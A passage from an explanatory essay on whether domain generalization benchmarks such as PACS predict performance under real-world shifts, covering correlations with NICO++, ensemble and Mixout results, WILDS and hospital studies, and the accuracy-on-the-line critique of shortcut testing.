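| MMD | 84.6 | 7.5 | 77.3 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Mixup | 84.6 | 7.5 | 78.9 | 3 | 20.25 |
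| GroupDRO | 84.4 | 9 | 77.6 | 7 | 4 |
| IRM | 83.5 | 10 | 77.5 | 8.5 | 2.25 |

The squared differences add up to 54, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 54}{10 \times 99} = 0.67$$

This is just above the 0.65 required for significance at the 5% level with ten methods. The same calculation gives 0.83 between Office-Home and NICO++ and 0.72 between DomainNet and NICO++. SWAD's gain is almost the same on PACS (2.6 points) and NICO++ (2.7 points), while CORAL's is larger on NICO++ (1.8 points) than on PACS (0.7 points).

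This is the strongest evidence in these comparisons that style datasets can stand in for other shifts, but it has weaknesses. NICO++ is a research benchmark built largely from web searches, so its photos don't come from a deployed system. Without SWAD, the correlation for the remaining nine methods falls to about 0.55, below the threshold. The correlation also depends on the network. It is 0.66 with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels but zero with a vision transformer, because eight of the ten methods then score within 0.6 points of one another on NICO++.

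A shared cause could also produce the agreement. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which is about language models, points out that a model with better accuracy on data like its training data will usually do better on every shifted dataset too. Two shifted test sets can then agree without having anything else in common. The remedy is a partial correlation, which removes the part that ordinary accuracy explains. If A and B are the scores on two shifted datasets and C is the score on new data from the training domains, it is

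$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Suppose the correlation between methods' scores on PACS and NICO++ is 0.67, and each correlates with ordinary accuracy at 0.8 (a figure made up for this example). The partial correlation, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is then (0.67 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.08. Nearly all the agreement would come from some methods training better models in general. A developer might be happy with such a method, but its score would not be evidence that it copes with shifts.

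### A large gain that PACS barely registered

Researchers have found larger gains on both kinds of data by combining many versions of a network. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods under one set-up. A deep ensemble trains 18 networks and averages their predictions, while DiWA averages the weights of 18 trained networks, so only one network has to be run.

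Their own method, Mixout, imitates an ensemble in a single training run. At each training step it swaps a random share of the network's current weights θ for the pretrained weights θ₀:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{step}} = m \odot \theta_0 + (1-m)\odot\theta$$

The mask m consists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For a ResNet-50 the swap rate is 0.8, and the weights in each filter (a small group that detects one pattern) are swapped together. If a weight was 0.50 after pretraining and is now 0.60, the network uses 0.50 in about four steps out of five. Each training step therefore uses a different mixture of pretrained and current weights, which prevents the network from depending on large changes from its pretrained state.

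The table shows gains over ERM with a ResNet-50. Large Dropout, the fourth method, randomly switches off a large share of the network's features during training.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | +1.39 | +1.31 | +0.63 | +1.48 |
| DiWA | +1.55 | +1.28 | −0.08 | +3.06 |
| Mixout | +0.28 | +1.68 | −0.79 | +5.80 |
| Large Dropout | −0.52 | +0.20 | −1.12 | −0.35 |
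| CORAL | −0.26 | +0.77 | −1.15 | −2.01 |

All five methods had effects in the same direction on PACS and Terra Incognita, which is better agreement than DomainBed's nine methods showed, but the sizes of the effects differed. Mixout gained 0.28 points on PACS, well within the margin of error, and nearly six points on Terra Incognita's wildlife photos, so a researcher who tested it only on PACS might have dropped it. On DomainNet, the largest of the style datasets, Mixout did worse than ERM.

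Mixout's gain on Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset, is uncertain. ERM's average there has a standard error of 2.33 points, so Mixout's lead is about 2.4 times its standard error. With three runs per method, it would need to be about 2.8 times to be statistically significant. With a vision transformer, Mixout led by 3.2 points on Terra Incognita, again about 2.4 standard errors, and by 0.75 points on PACS. The wildlife gain is less likely to be luck because it appeared with both networks.

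Aminbeidokhti and colleagues attribute the gain to Terra Incognita having the largest diversity shift in DomainBed, which networks with many redundant features should handle better. But Ye and colleagues measured a diversity shift nearly as large in PACS, so diversity shift alone can hardly explain why the gain is twenty times as large on Terra Incognita as on PACS.

ERM got 52.6% on Terra Incognita in this comparison and 47.2% in DomainBed's first edition. The 5.4-point difference between two versions of plain training is almost as large as the gain from Mixout.

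SWAD follows the same pattern as the methods that combine networks. It reached about 50% accuracy on Terra Incognita in its 2021 paper, roughly four points above DomainBed's ERM. The methods with the best record on both kinds of data average weights or stay close to pretrained ones, and none depends on the training domains being different styles. Methods that make features alike across domains have been less consistent, as CORAL's results show.

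### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS in 2021 because they thought the usual datasets under-represented the shifts that occur in deployment. For each of its ten datasets, they checked that the shift substantially lowers accuracy by comparing accuracy on the shifted data with what a model could reach without the shift. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, ERM got about 93% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and about 70% on slides from an unseen hospital.

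WILDS compared ERM, CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO. On Camelyon17, CORAL reached about 60% accuracy, ten points below ERM, with IRM and GroupDRO in between. Repeated runs of the same method differed by several points, so the ranking is uncertain, but no method came near closing the gap between the training hospitals and the new one. On iWildCam, CORAL beat ERM by about two points on a score that weights every species equally, while IRM scored only about half as high as ERM. On satellite images from the worst-performing region, all four were within about two points of each other, with ERM narrowly first.

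CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM on the style datasets, but on WILDS it beat ERM on one set of photos and lost to it on the other two. Its style scores would therefore have been a poor reason for a developer to choose it, though this evidence comes from only four methods and noisy runs.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarizes WILDS as showing that large gaps persist on natural shifts "even for methods excelling on synthetic tasks". The evidence for large gaps is strong, but the claim about methods that excel on synthetic tasks relies on comparing the WILDS results with those of other studies, because Koh and colleagues did not run the style datasets.

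Wiles and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2022, in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 networks to test 19 methods on artificial images and on real photos and slides. Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, they found real progress over plain training, mostly from pretraining and from altering the training images. But the best method changed with the dataset and the kind of shift, so a method's win on one shift, whether of style or of hospital, is weak evidence that it will win on another.

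### Hospitals

In 2021, Haoran Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods on chest X-rays and on patient records from several hospitals. On the X-rays, none of the methods consistently beat ERM by a significant margin. On the patient records, there were limited gains, but only in some of the cases where the researchers had introduced a shift themselves. *Failure to Achieve Domain Invariance With Domain Generalization Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Korevaar and colleagues, reports that failure on medical images.

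*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) describes two ways that methods such as CORAL and DANN, which aim for domain-invariant features, can fail. Many methods make features alike across the training domains but not on the unseen one, and the error grows as the features there become less alike. In other cases, as with the tissue slides in Camelyon17, the features become alike across all domains but worse at describing images from the unseen one.

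A network trained on slides that three hospitals stained differently can make them indistinguishable by ignoring the stain, as intended. It can also do so by blurring fine detail in the nuclei that looks sharper under one hospital's scanner, but that detail might have identified the tumour at a fourth hospital. This is less of a problem with sketches and paintings of the seven PACS classes, because an outline is enough to tell a giraffe from a guitar.

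Some methods first tested on PACS have also helped with other photos. MixStyle improved recognition of people across security cameras, and training on restyled images helped networks interpret real road scenes. Both shifts involve colour and contrast, which these methods alter. The X-ray and tissue results give no similar reason to expect the method that does best on PACS to help in a hospital.

### Accuracy on the line

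ERM may do well because many of these tests favor the same models as ordinary tests. When researchers train many networks and plot each one's accuracy on new images from the training domains against its accuracy on the shifted data, the points often fall close to a rising line. *Accuracy on the Line* reported this for variants of ImageNet and for two WILDS datasets, the satellite images and the iWildCam wildlife photos.

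The line is straight only after a transformation. If a_in is accuracy on the training domains, a_out is accuracy on the shifted data, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\mathrm{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\mathrm{in}})$$

With α = −0.8 and β = 1, for example, a network with 90% accuracy on the training domains gets about 68% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 80%. In this case, anything that improves accuracy on the training domains also improves it on the shifted data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly concluded from their own results that standard techniques for doing better on familiar data are very effective on unfamiliar data.

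Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a dataset cannot test domain generalization methods if networks' accuracy on the test domain rises in a line with their accuracy on the training domains. The methods are supposed to stop a network from using shortcuts, which are cues that go with the label in training but not elsewhere. If a shortcut did harm on the test data, the networks that exploited it best would score highest on the training domains and badly on the test domain, which would break the line. A clean line therefore means that the test data contain no harmful change in the shortcuts.

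Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. In one dataset, many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a network learned to look for the tube. In an invented example, a network that relies on the lung might be right 80% of the time everywhere, while one that relies on the tube might be right 90% of the time at the training hospitals.

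- At a second hospital that also X-rays many treated patients, the tube network is right 85% of the time. It wins in training and in testing, so the test rewards the shortcut.
- In an emergency department that X-rays patients before treatment, nobody has a tube. The tube network calls every lung healthy, and if half the patients have a collapsed lung, it is right 50% of the time. The order reverses, and the test exposes the shortcut.

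Both shifts are real, and the tube network loses accuracy in both, but only the second can show that a method ignoring the tube is better. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by Salaudeen and others, gives the general condition. The shortcut's link with the label must reverse in the test domain or become weak enough compared with the noise.

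On a benchmark with accuracy on the line, where models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the test domain, invariance can therefore improve a method's score only by accident. A method that discards a cue loses accuracy on the training domains and also on the test domain, because the cue still predicts the label there. Methods that train better networks in general, such as weight averaging, have the advantage, which fits the results on PACS, NICO++ and Terra Incognita.

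Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the image datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS, so the objection applies to deployment data as well as drawings. Replacing PACS with iWildCam would bring the images closer to practice but, by this criterion, would not give a better test of whether a method avoids shortcuts.

On the style datasets, accuracy on the training style sometimes predicts accuracy on a new style and sometimes doesn't. When networks are trained on DomainNet's clipart and tested on its sketches, their accuracy on sketches rises steadily with their accuracy on clipart. When they are trained on PACS sketches and tested on photos, networks with almost the same accuracy on sketches differ widely on photos. Networks trained on DomainNet's infographics do badly on its quickdraw doodles, however well they do on infographics. Terra Incognita can also show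 no clear trend between accuracy at two of its camera sites.

However, a dataset isn't necessarily a good test just because training and test scores don't fall on a line. The scores form a flat pattern when every network fails the task, and they may scatter because of luck in training. For example, the wide spread in test error among Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's PACS checkpoints may be due to chance as much as to different cues. To show that a shortcut hurt test performance, a researcher would need to find that networks that rely on it more score higher in training and lower in testing.

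PACS may meet this criterion better than its critics allow, at least for texture, which is missing from sketches just as chest tubes are missing in the emergency department. But sketches can't test for a shortcut that survives the change of style, and they don't test whether a model relies on chest tubes or on the trees in a camera's background.

Averages can also conceal a harmful shortcut. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, which searches for groups of test images on which the rising line breaks down. It found such groups across widely used benchmarks. The groups were "semantically coherent", meaning that their images had something recognizable in common, which makes it less likely that the search turned them up by chance. On a wildlife dataset, such a group might be foxes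 photographed in clearings where the training photos showed deer. A method that handled those foxes correctly might raise the overall average by only a fraction of a point, and a leaderboard would show it as tied with ERM.

Better tests of this kind would need shifts that suddenly change a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events outside a researcher's control that change how data arise, such as a pandemic. A hospital's X-rays from before and after such an event could differ in patients, equipment and routines, while a collapsed lung would look the same.
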